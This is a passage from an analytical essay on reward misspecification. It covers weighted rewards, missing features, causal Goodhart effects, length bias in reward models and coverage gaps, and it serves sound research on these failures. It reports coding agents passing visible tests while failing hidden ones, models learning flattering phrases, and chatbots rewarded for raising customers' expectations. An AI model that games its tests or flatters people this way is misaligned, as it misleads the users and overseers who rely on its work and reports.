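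The score covers all of training, so weights that merely speed up learning rank highly, and which weights do that depends on the algorithm. A designer who keeps the best-performing weights may therefore be learning about the algorithm rather than the goal. These numbers don't show that the best policy changes with the algorithm, although changing the discount factor changes the feature totals and can change the best policy too.

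Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Seven were undergraduates, so calling the group experts slightly overstates their experience. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward function whose best policy fails the task in at least some layouts.

One participant assigned a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. These weights work when the food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 per step. In the smaller of the two grids used, the food and water are 3 to 9 steps apart. An agent that sets out for the food has a 27% chance of becoming thirsty within 3 steps and a 61% chance within 9, and each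 thirsty step on the way back earns 0.55 less than staying at the water. The same weights therefore fail once the food and water are far enough apart.

The participants' reasoning explains many of these mistakes. Most participants (83%) chose weights by asking how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. But a weight multiplies a total over many steps, so nobody can tell whether it is right by looking at a single step.

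Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted: they had tried a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence, because a function counted as clearly better if it gained 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, which averages only 4 steps per 200-step episode. The researchers advise practitioners to write two versions of the reward function, one that states the task and one that serves as a setting to help the algorithm learn, so that tuning the second leaves the first intact.

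### Several rewards for one language model

Developers of language models now often reward a model for several things at once, such as correctness, brevity and proper formatting. The usual method is again a weighted sum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes it as a standard approach with prescribed weights, and *SAW* (2026) reports that developers normally keep these weights fixed throughout training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that someone has to tune them by hand. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes that the right weights are known.

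The weights a developer writes down may not be the ones that take effect. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several responses to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that this can let a reward component that varies a lot dominate the others, whatever the intended weights.

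Sometimes a weight has no effect. Suppose all four responses to a hard question are wrong, and two of them are short. With a length weight of 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. With a length weight of 0.25, they are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets into +1, +1, −1 and −1, so both weights push the model equally hard towards short answers.

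Some researchers correct for differences in how much the rewards vary. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales the rewards by their variance so that all of them contribute evenly, which it says avoids manual tuning. But giving every reward equal influence is also a choice of weights, and it is right only if the designer cares about them equally. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) divides each weight by the reward's standard deviation, then doubles the weight for staying on topic, a factor chosen by performance on development data. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weights during training. When no user preferences are available, it bases them on how much learning each objective improves the model overall. This method may well train a better model, but it can't determine how much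 accuracy a particular user would give up for a shorter answer.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, directly tested the effect of changing a weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly increased only at 0.25. The results were similar with GRPO and with their own method, GDPO, which rescales each reward separately before adding them. The cancellation described above therefore can't be the whole explanation.

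Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, because a model learns to be brief much sooner than it learns to be right. The threshold argument is a complementary explanation. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time when it writes at length and 10% of the time when it keeps within the limit. Ignoring the rescaling, the average reward is 0.4 for a long answer and 0.1 plus the length weight for a short one. Long answers therefore get a higher average reward only when the weight is below 0.3, so short answers are favored at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

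What worked better was to pay the length reward only when the answer was also correct. In the same example, a short answer then earns at most 0.2, and the long answer wins at all four weights. The results on AIME went the same way:

| Model | Correct answers | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

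With this conditional reward, lowering the length weight also steadily increased overlong answers, as expected. Replacing the feature "short" with "short and correct" made the weights work, and no weighting of the two original features can reproduce that change. Knox and colleagues raise the same possibility for driving, where success may mean reaching the destination without a collision, but a weighted sum lets enough progress make up for a crash.

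## Wrong or missing features

When a proxy has the right features, some set of weights would make it correct. With the wrong features, there may be no such weights. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* groups these cases as ontological errors, but the four proxies under that label go wrong in three ways:

- Two use a different measure of the same concept: velocity instead of commute time, and health risk instead of treatment cost.
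- One lacks a feature, the political cost of COVID restrictions.
- One has a superfluous feature, the penalty for shooting in Riverraid.

A superfluous feature is the easiest to fix, because the designer can delete it. It does harm only if it changes which policy scores highest. An extra feature can also overlap with another. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. If the right penalty for a collision is 100, including 20 for repairs, a separate repair term raises the total to 120, which has the same effect as setting the collision weight 20% too high. They suggest removing the overlap from all but one of the features, or giving it a feature of its own.

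### Velocity in place of commute time

In the traffic experiment, larger networks raised the average velocity by parking cars on the ramp, which can make the average commute longer. As a rough example, suppose ten cars each drive 1 km at 10 m/s, which takes 100 seconds. Now suppose the agent holds one car on the ramp, and the other nine speed up to 14 m/s and take about 71 seconds. The held car never arrives, so we count its commute as 600 seconds, the length of the simulation. The average velocity rises to 12.6 m/s, but the average commute rises to about 124 seconds.

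| | All ten cars drive | One car stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Mean velocity | 10 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| Mean commute time | 100 s | about 124 s |

The mean velocity across cars counts a stopped car as zero, however long it stands there. Holding the car lowers this mean by 1 m/s, but the nine faster cars raise it by 3.6 m/s. The mean trip time includes the held car's whole delay, which raises it by 50 seconds, while the other nine cars' shorter trips lower it by only about 26 seconds.

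The two measures can disagree even before a car stops completely, and they are sure to agree only when all the cars move at the same speed. If nine cars drive at 14 m/s, the mean velocity is above 10 m/s whatever the tenth car's speed, but the mean commute is longer than 100 seconds if the tenth car drives at less than 2.8 m/s.

Commute time can fail too, depending on how the designer computes it. If the simulation ended after 300 seconds, the mean commute with one car held would be about 94 seconds, so holding the car would look like an improvement. Averaging only the completed trips would be worse, because the held car would drop out of the average and the mean would be 71 seconds.

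### What optimization does to a missing feature

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts. People who write either one have to turn their intentions into something they can implement, and they leave out some of what they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how an optimizer affects the missing parts.

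Their model describes the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U increases with each one. The attributes compete for resources because a cost function C also increases with each one, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a minimum. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and it changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible. The model makes no other assumption about how the robot optimizes.

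Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so U is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, added together. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being but low revenue and engagement quality.

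| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility first rises with the proxy, reaching 20, its highest possible value. The proxy then keeps rising while true utility falls below its starting value.

Diversity ends up at zero because, as long as any is left, the robot can raise the proxy by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue. A state with some diversity left therefore can't have the highest proxy value. The same argument applies to every attribute outside the proxy, so if the process settles anywhere, all of them will be at their minimum.

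As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this outcome isn't necessarily bad. Their main theorem applies when, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than u. In that case, for any utility level, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility down to that level or lower, provided that some missing attribute has a low enough minimum.

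Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. The condition holds if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, each attribute contributes separately to utility and resource use, and each unit increase in an attribute takes at least some fixed amount of resource.

The recommender example doesn't quite fit this theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. Because of the squaring, a diversity of −3 uses as many resources as a diversity of 3, so cutting diversity below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. The robot gains nothing by doing that, so true utility stops falling at 14.14 however low the minimum is.

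### When a missing feature is harmless

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth tests the model with a simpler example. The world has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25.

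Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If they both start at 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the compactness condition holds. The minimum on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would be about −5.7. A missing feature is therefore much less dangerous if its worst possible level is tolerable. One NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) similarly summarizes the theorem as the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

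The assumption of shared resources matters at least as much. The pacifist Riverraid proxy was harmless because surviving longer also earned the points that the proxy left out. In the COVID case, however, the early rules that kept infections down also made the policy unpopular.

Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean any combination of rooms, so the rooms don't compete for resources. Suppose its owner values all three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching to a plan with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the other two more. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe if the omitted features together matter less than any single included feature. This works when each room is either clean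 or not, but it fails when features vary by degree, because the robot can then give up a lot of a minor feature for a little of a major one.

A missing feature is also harmless if it is always the worse use of resources. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses the same resources as a unit of x but is worth twice as much, so driving x to its minimum maximizes true utility. Diminishing returns make this less likely, since the last bit of a neglected feature tends to be worth more than another bit of an abundant one.

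The argument about freed resources also assumes that increasing a measured attribute always raises the proxy. Suppose the proxy in the happiness example stopped increasing once happiness reached 4. The robot could then stop with happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, for a true utility of 6. But it could also stop with beauty at 0, which gives the same proxy value, so capping the proxy removes the guarantee of harm but doesn't make the outcome safe.

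Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit. For example, squeezing the values of x + y into the range from 0 to 1, without changing how states rank, violates the condition. The robot still drives beauty to zero and causes a loss, although the loss can no longer be unlimited.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds when starting with 3 of each attribute, but not with 2 of each. Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but designers can still use it in practice by asking, for each omitted feature, whether any gain on the proxy could make up for having that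 feature at its minimum.

These results all describe where optimization ends, not how quickly it gets there. A weak optimizer may stop while the proxy is still helping. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly prove that, in their own model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. They add that most reward hacking in earlier research is benign, that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective, and that it is unclear how easily designers could avoid the scenario Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

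### Holding features constant or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, one of which is to make the robot hold every missing attribute at its current level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in true utility. This can leave little room for improvement. At the start of the recommender example, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resources, so a robot that must preserve both can't improve anything. The robot would also have to protect a long list of things that nobody wrote down, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing this reliably will remain hard.

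The other remedy is for a person to replace the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could wreck a missing attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which changes other attributes no more than its gains require. The person then chooses for the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommender example, these are initially revenue and engagement quality, at 1/2 each, compared with 1/14 for the other two. The designers' proxy is therefore right at first, and their mistake is to keep it after all four attributes reach 5.

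These updates have to be frequent enough to catch that point. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that this matters even when every change to the world is reversible. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the person puts the most and least valuable attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else constant.

Neth objects that choosing these proxies requires measuring every feature and knowing how much each one currently adds to true utility, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers to optimize the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that is difficult when the effects are delayed or something else is causing the decline.

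### Why tuning the weights doesn't help

Adjusting the weights on revenue and engagement quality would not fix the recommender's loss of diversity. With any positive weights, the robot still maximizes the proxy by taking all the resources it can from diversity and well-being, and the weights only determine how it divides them between revenue and engagement quality. True utility is 14.14 with equal weights and approaches 10 as one weight dominates, so no setting gets near the 20 that was possible. A more elaborate formula wouldn't help either, because the same argument applies to any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it includes.

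Two policies with the same totals for all the included features get the same score under any weights, even if one is far worse on a missing feature. One can describe the missing feature as having a weight of zero, but a designer can't raise that weight without measuring the feature. The designer has to find the feature and add it, as Knox and colleagues recommend.

Adding a missing feature to the proxy doesn't guarantee a good result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which some proxies that depend on every attribute are still catastrophic. But once the feature is in the proxy, the designer can at least tune its weight.

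Tuning the weights can appear to work despite a missing feature if an included feature is correlated with it. For example, if diverse recommendations were the easiest way to improve engagement quality, a higher weight on engagement quality would also protect diversity, until the system found a way to improve engagement quality without diversity.

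## Rewarding a correlate instead of a part of the goal

A measured feature can stand in for an unmeasured one as long as the two move together, and how long that lasts depends on why they do. A school that wants its students to learn algebra could reward a constituent of that goal (something the goal partly consists in), a cause of learning, an effect of learning, or a mere correlate, which accompanies learning because some third thing produces both. In an ordinary school year, all four may rise and fall with learning, but they differ in what happens to learning when someone raises one of them directly.

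| What the school rewards | Relation to learning algebra | What happens when someone raises it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to solve equations | Constituent | Learning increases, other things being equal |
| Attending class | Cause | Learning increases if the students pay attention |
| Exam grades | Effect | The grades change and the learning doesn't |
| Asking questions in class | Correlate (interest in the subject leads to both) | Students ask more questions and may learn no more than before |

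The attendance and question examples come from *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). A teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more might start grading students on how many they ask. Students would then probably ask many questions that get in the way of learning. Attendance is more likely to cause learning, but Manheim points out that students who come only because attendance is counted may sleep or disrupt the class. Increasing a cause therefore helps only while the steps between it and the goal still work.

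### Three ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart, in which acting on the proxy fails to move the goal, into three patterns. In the diagrams below, arrows run from causes to effects, and bold type marks what the regulator changes.

| Pattern | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on a shared cause | goal ← **shared cause** → metric | A teacher trains general test-taking skills, which affect the scores on two different tests |
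| Intervention on an intermediary | goal → **intermediary** → metric | A nurse gives every patient a drug that lowers fever, which is the step between infection and the thermometer reading |
| Metric manipulation | goal → **metric** | A teacher changes the grades |

The fever drug makes the readings look healthy without curing the infection, and changing the grades doesn't teach the students anything. Intervening on a shared cause, however, can improve the goal. For example, better test-taking skills may well raise both scores. But once every student has these skills, the remaining differences on one test predict differences on the other less well, so optimizing the first score further may achieve little or even do harm.

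All of this can happen without a mistake about how the world works. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and the windmills slow the wind.

### The same correlation under selection and intervention

Suppose a language model's answers vary in length and quality, with a correlation of 0.8. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation exists because informative answers tend to be both longer and better:

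length = informativeness + noise₁

quality = informativeness + noise₂

Informativeness has variance 0.8 and each noise term has variance 0.2. All three are independent and normally distributed.

If we generate many answers and keep the longest tenth, their average length is 1.75 and their average quality is 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.40. Selection works well here because longer answers are more informative on average. If we instead pad ordinary answers until each is 1.75 units longer, their quality doesn't change.

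The correlation alone can't warn us about this, because other causal structures produce exactly the same one.

| Why length and quality correlate at 0.8 | Gain in quality from keeping the longest tenth | Gain in quality from adding 1.75 units of length |
|---|---|---|
| Length improves quality | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Quality increases length | 1.40 | 0 |
| Informativeness increases both | 1.40 | 0 |

In the shared-cause case, a designer could instead train the model to be more informative. Raising informativeness by 1.75 raises both length and quality by 1.75. However, if every answer then had the same informativeness, only the noise terms would vary, and keeping the longest answers would not improve quality. The assumption that padding has no effect on quality is also probably too favorable. If readers dislike padding enough that each unit lowers quality by 0.3, adding 1.75 units lowers quality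 by about 0.5.

It isn't obvious whether training a language model counts as selection or intervention. Developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sets out the ideal solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward/λ)

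where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty. Ideal training therefore only changes how often the model gives answers that it could already give, which is a form of selection. With the normal distributions above and length as the reward, it raises average length by 1/λ and average quality by 0.8/λ.

But selection this strong can pick out answers that the original model almost never gave. Suppose the original model gives three kinds of answer, and the reward is again length.

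| Answer | Length | Quality | Original share | Share at λ = 2 | Share at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 60% | 33% | 2% |
| Long and informative | 4 | 4 | 39.9% | 59% | 12% |
| Padded | 12 | 2 | 0.1% | 8% | 86% |
| Average quality | | | 2.80 | 3.18 | 2.23 |

Mild training helps because it mostly replaces short answers with informative ones. Stronger training fills the output with padding, as if someone had added words by hand. These padded answers fit the examples of both causal and extremal Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which also use answer length. In the causal example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better. In the extremal example, longer answers are always better in the training data but stop being better beyond it.

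### Answer length in learned reward models

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using people's judgments of which is better. The usual assumption is that people prefer the first answer with probability

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. The reward model can pick up a preference for length in two ways.

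A reward model can learn to favor length in two ways. In the first, raters judge fairly, but better answers in the data are usually longer, so length helps the network predict which answer wins. In the second, raters favor length itself. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest in their survey that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward is about 0.41 points higher for the longer one. More data of the same kind would only make that 0.41 estimate more precise.

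In an early report of this pattern, *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and found a strong correlation between score and length. Optimizing for such a score tends to lengthen the answers. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues reports that Singhal and colleagues found answers grew longer over training as models padded them with repetition and empty phrases, and that length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains from training. The survey describes a similar bias in models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, which give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. Models that reason at length may also repeat thoughts or correct themselves needlessly.

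### Does length itself earn the reward?

A correlation between score and length doesn't show that adding words raises the score. The reward model may be responding to the information that long answers contain. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) try to separate these effects by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only one attribute.

The rewriter changes other things too. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't itself affect the reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the rewrite to restore the original attribute. The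 second rewrite starts with a vowel again, has no typos and also scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

This works if the unwanted changes are the same on average in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. In the typo experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the simple comparison and the single rewrite became less accurate.

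They then tested several leading reward models and found that length affected rewards much less than the simple comparison suggests. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. One of the models was a revision of another, intended to remove several biases, including length bias. They estimate that the revision reduced length bias less than it seemed to and may have started penalizing complexity.

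That is good evidence against reading a scatter plot of scores and lengths as a measure of bias, but it doesn't make length safe to optimize. Changing only the length of an answer is hard to define, since lengthening it may add facts, padding or both. The estimate is also an average over ordinary answers, whereas an optimizer selects the answers with the highest scores. In the three-answer example, the padded answers caused the damage although they were only one in a thousand. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how their measure translates into the behaviour of a language model trained on the reward.

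The direction of the bias can also change. On mathematics problems, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave much lower scores to longer answers. The paper's own model, which separates the features that should determine the reward from those that shouldn't, was far less sensitive to length. But the test plots the average score against length for the preferred answers, so it has the weakness Reber and colleagues identified. Harder problems may need longer solutions and get lower scores, even from a reward model that ignores length.

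### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction for length bias is a fixed penalty per character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.001 points as a baseline, so 1,000 extra characters lower the score by one point. Its own method changes the activity of selected neurons as the reward model scores an answer. It handles five biases at once, with seven options for how many neurons to change for each, and its search tries 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations.

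A fixed penalty treats every extra character as equally important. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025) instead train an ordinary reward model, fit a curve to the relation between length and reward, and use the curve to separate length from the reward.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort answers into groups by length and penalize the reward model during training if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. One version compares the groups across all answers, and a "conditional" version compares them separately for preferred and rejected answers.

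These corrections can remove information about quality from the score along with the effect of length. In the earlier example, an ideal reward model's score would equal informativeness, which has a correlation of 0.89 with both quality and length. A method that requires scores to be unrelated to length would treat this ideal model as badly biased. Fitting a line to score and length and subtracting it from the score lowers the correlation with quality from 0.89 to 0.40. Requiring scores to be independent of length is right only if nothing else makes good answers longer. The conditional version allows a larger difference between good and bad answers, but it still penalizes the link between length and quality within each group.

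Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested their method with Llama-3 8B, a fairly small language model. In the length experiment, which covered many training runs, both versions of the method gave better trade-offs than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and stronger regularization ranked shorter answers higher.

Their experiment on flattery has clearer numbers. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%, then trained language models on the resulting rewards. For each test prompt, they sampled 50 answers and checked whether all 50 contained the phrase.

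| Reward model | Prompts for which all 50 answers contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Causal, all answers compared | 62.64% |
| Causal, conditional | 19.78% |

The drop may be smaller than it looks, because a single answer without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a rate of about 97% per answer would produce the 19.78%, compared with 99.8% per answer for the ordinary model. The user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that the method can weaken the link between a phrase and the reward, but it can't show that the model became more truthful.

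Another experiment shows the harm in removing too much. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic. They measured bias, ideally zero, as the tendency to call a review positive or negative because it mentions the topic. The accuracy figures below are for reviews that mention the topic.

| Topic | Measure | Ordinary | Causal, all answers compared | Causal, conditional |
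|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, in Yelp reviews | Bias | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 |
| | Accuracy | 71.47% | 98.35% | 99.04% |
| Music, in IMDB film reviews | Bias | 13.49 | 9.52 | 2.86 |
| | Accuracy | 73.98% | 88.35% | 55.73% |

Removing the bias also made the model far more accurate on the Yelp reviews. On the film reviews, the conditional version had the least bias but was not much more accurate than random guessing. Random guessing has no topic bias either, so a low bias score means little without the accuracy.

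A more direct approach is to put the intervention into the training data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for superficial traits that affect a reward model's scores, adds such a trait to the rejected answers while trying to keep their content the same, and trains the reward model to still prefer the other answers. This doesn't require quality and length to be unrelated, so it avoids the problem with the ideal reward model. But only the rejected answers get the trait, so the reward model could also learn to penalize it. Adding the trait equally often to preferred and rejected answers would remove that incentive.

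### Whether constituents are safe to reward

Rewarding only parts of the goal can also go wrong. Raising one part is sure to help only if everything else stays the same, and nothing in such a reward stops an optimizer from changing other things. The content recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model was rewarded for ad revenue and engagement quality, both of which its designers wanted, and it raised them by lowering diversity and community well-being.

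A reward that includes every part of the goal can still give one part too much weight. Gans proves that if different weights favor different answers, a model trained hard on one fixed set of weights does worse, on average, than an ideal system that learns the right weights for each use and then picks the best answer. Suppose a model can give either of two answers, each scored from 0 to 1 on accuracy and brevity.

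| | Accuracy | Brevity | Value if accuracy counts for 80% | Value if accuracy counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Brief answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

A model trained for the first kind of user always gives the detailed answer. If half the users are of the second kind, its average value is 0.585, while choosing the right answer for each user would give 0.785. Accuracy and brevity are both part of what each kind of user wants, so the loss comes entirely from the weights. The comparison favors the ideal system, which has to know what each user wants and search for the best answer every time.

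Nor does a correlate become safe because it correlates with a constituent. Manheim points out that tall people are better at basketball and so are well-coordinated people, yet taller people tend to be less coordinated. If a proxy has correlation a with a constituent, and the constituent has correlation b with the goal, the correlation between the proxy and the goal can be as low as

a × b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

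If a and b are both 0.8, the correlation between the proxy and the goal is at least 0.28, so it must be positive. At 0.7, the minimum is slightly below zero, and at 0.5 it is −0.5. Answer length could therefore correlate at 0.5 with thoroughness, and thoroughness at 0.5 with quality, while longer answers are worse on the whole because readers also value brevity. A designer has to compare the proxy with the whole goal, because checking it against only one part can give the wrong sign even before any optimization.

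## Proxies that cover only part of the range of states

A proxy can have the right features and weights and still fail because it covers too few situations. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* calls this a scope error, but the term can describe two different problems.

- In a **coverage gap**, the designer measures only part of the domain. A city has speed sensors on its highways but not on its local streets, or a firm counts this quarter's profit but not the next quarter's.
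- In an **extrapolation error**, the proxy gives a value everywhere, but the designer chose or checked those values in only some situations. Elsewhere they are unreliable.

The designer usually knows about a coverage gap, because the roads without sensors are easy to list, whereas an extrapolation error can involve a situation the designer never considered.

### Coverage gaps

If D is the measured region, the proxy is the true reward multiplied by an indicator:

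proxy(s, a) = R(s, a) × 1_D(s)

The indicator 1_D(s) equals 1 if the state s is in D and 0 otherwise. Because value is a sum over states and actions, the true value splits into a part from inside D and a part from outside it, and the proxy value is the inside part. Therefore

change in true value = change in proxy value + change outside D

Suppose a traffic system lowers highway delay by sending cars onto local streets. The figures are thousands of hours of delay per day.

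| | Highway delay (measured) | Street delay (unmeasured) | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| After | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The proxy improves by 20 while total delay gets worse by 10, because every hour saved on the highway adds an hour and a half on the streets. If it added only half an hour, street delay would rise to 20, total delay would fall to 30, and the same proxy would have helped. We can't tell from the reward formula which case we are in, since that depends on the roads. If the system had no effect on the streets, the coverage gap would be harmless.

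Scoring unmeasured states as zero can change which behavior the proxy favors. Suppose an agent can spend all its time in a measured state, where the true reward is −1 per step, or in an unmeasured one, where it is −2. With a total discounted time of 10, the true values are −10 and −20, but the proxy values are −10 and 0, so the agent chooses the unmeasured state. Now add 3 to every true reward before setting the unmeasured ones to zero. The true values become 20 and 10, which leaves their ranking unchanged, but the proxy values become 20 and 0, so the agent chooses the measured state. A designer who can't measure every state can therefore choose a scale on which zero is a bad score. The drawback is that the agent will stay in the measured states even when leaving would be better.

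### Short horizons

A proxy with a short horizon fails to cover later times, because it equals the true reward for the first H steps and zero afterwards. Suppose a machine earns 7 per quarter if its owner maintains it. Skipping maintenance raises earnings to 10 in the first quarter but lowers them to 4 in every later quarter.

| Quarters counted | Maintain | Skip maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
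| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 22 |

An agent skips maintenance if it counts only one quarter, but not if it counts three or more. Heavy discounting also leads an agent to skip maintenance. If the machine runs forever, skipping scores higher whenever the discount factor per quarter is below 0.5. Skipping is then a mistake only if the owner cares more about later quarters than the discount factor implies.

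Ratings of chatbots can have this problem too. According to *RLHS* (2025), developers of chatbots that advise customers use ratings of the conversation, which don't reflect whether the customer's decision turned out well. This can reward a chatbot for raising customers' expectations. *RLHS* proposes showing raters a simulated outcome of the decision before they give a rating. The reward then covers a longer period, but any error in the simulation becomes an error in the reward.

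### Measuring more

Measuring more of the domain is the obvious remedy for a coverage gap, but there is very little experimental evidence about how well this works. The only scope proxy in Pan and colleagues' experiments also measured the wrong quantity.

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on proxies with partial coverage comes from software. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, often revise a program until it passes a set of tests they can see. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that passing these tests acts as a reward. Far more programs pass the tests than meet the specification, because the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs.

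*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests check whether the features work together, which the specification also requires. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

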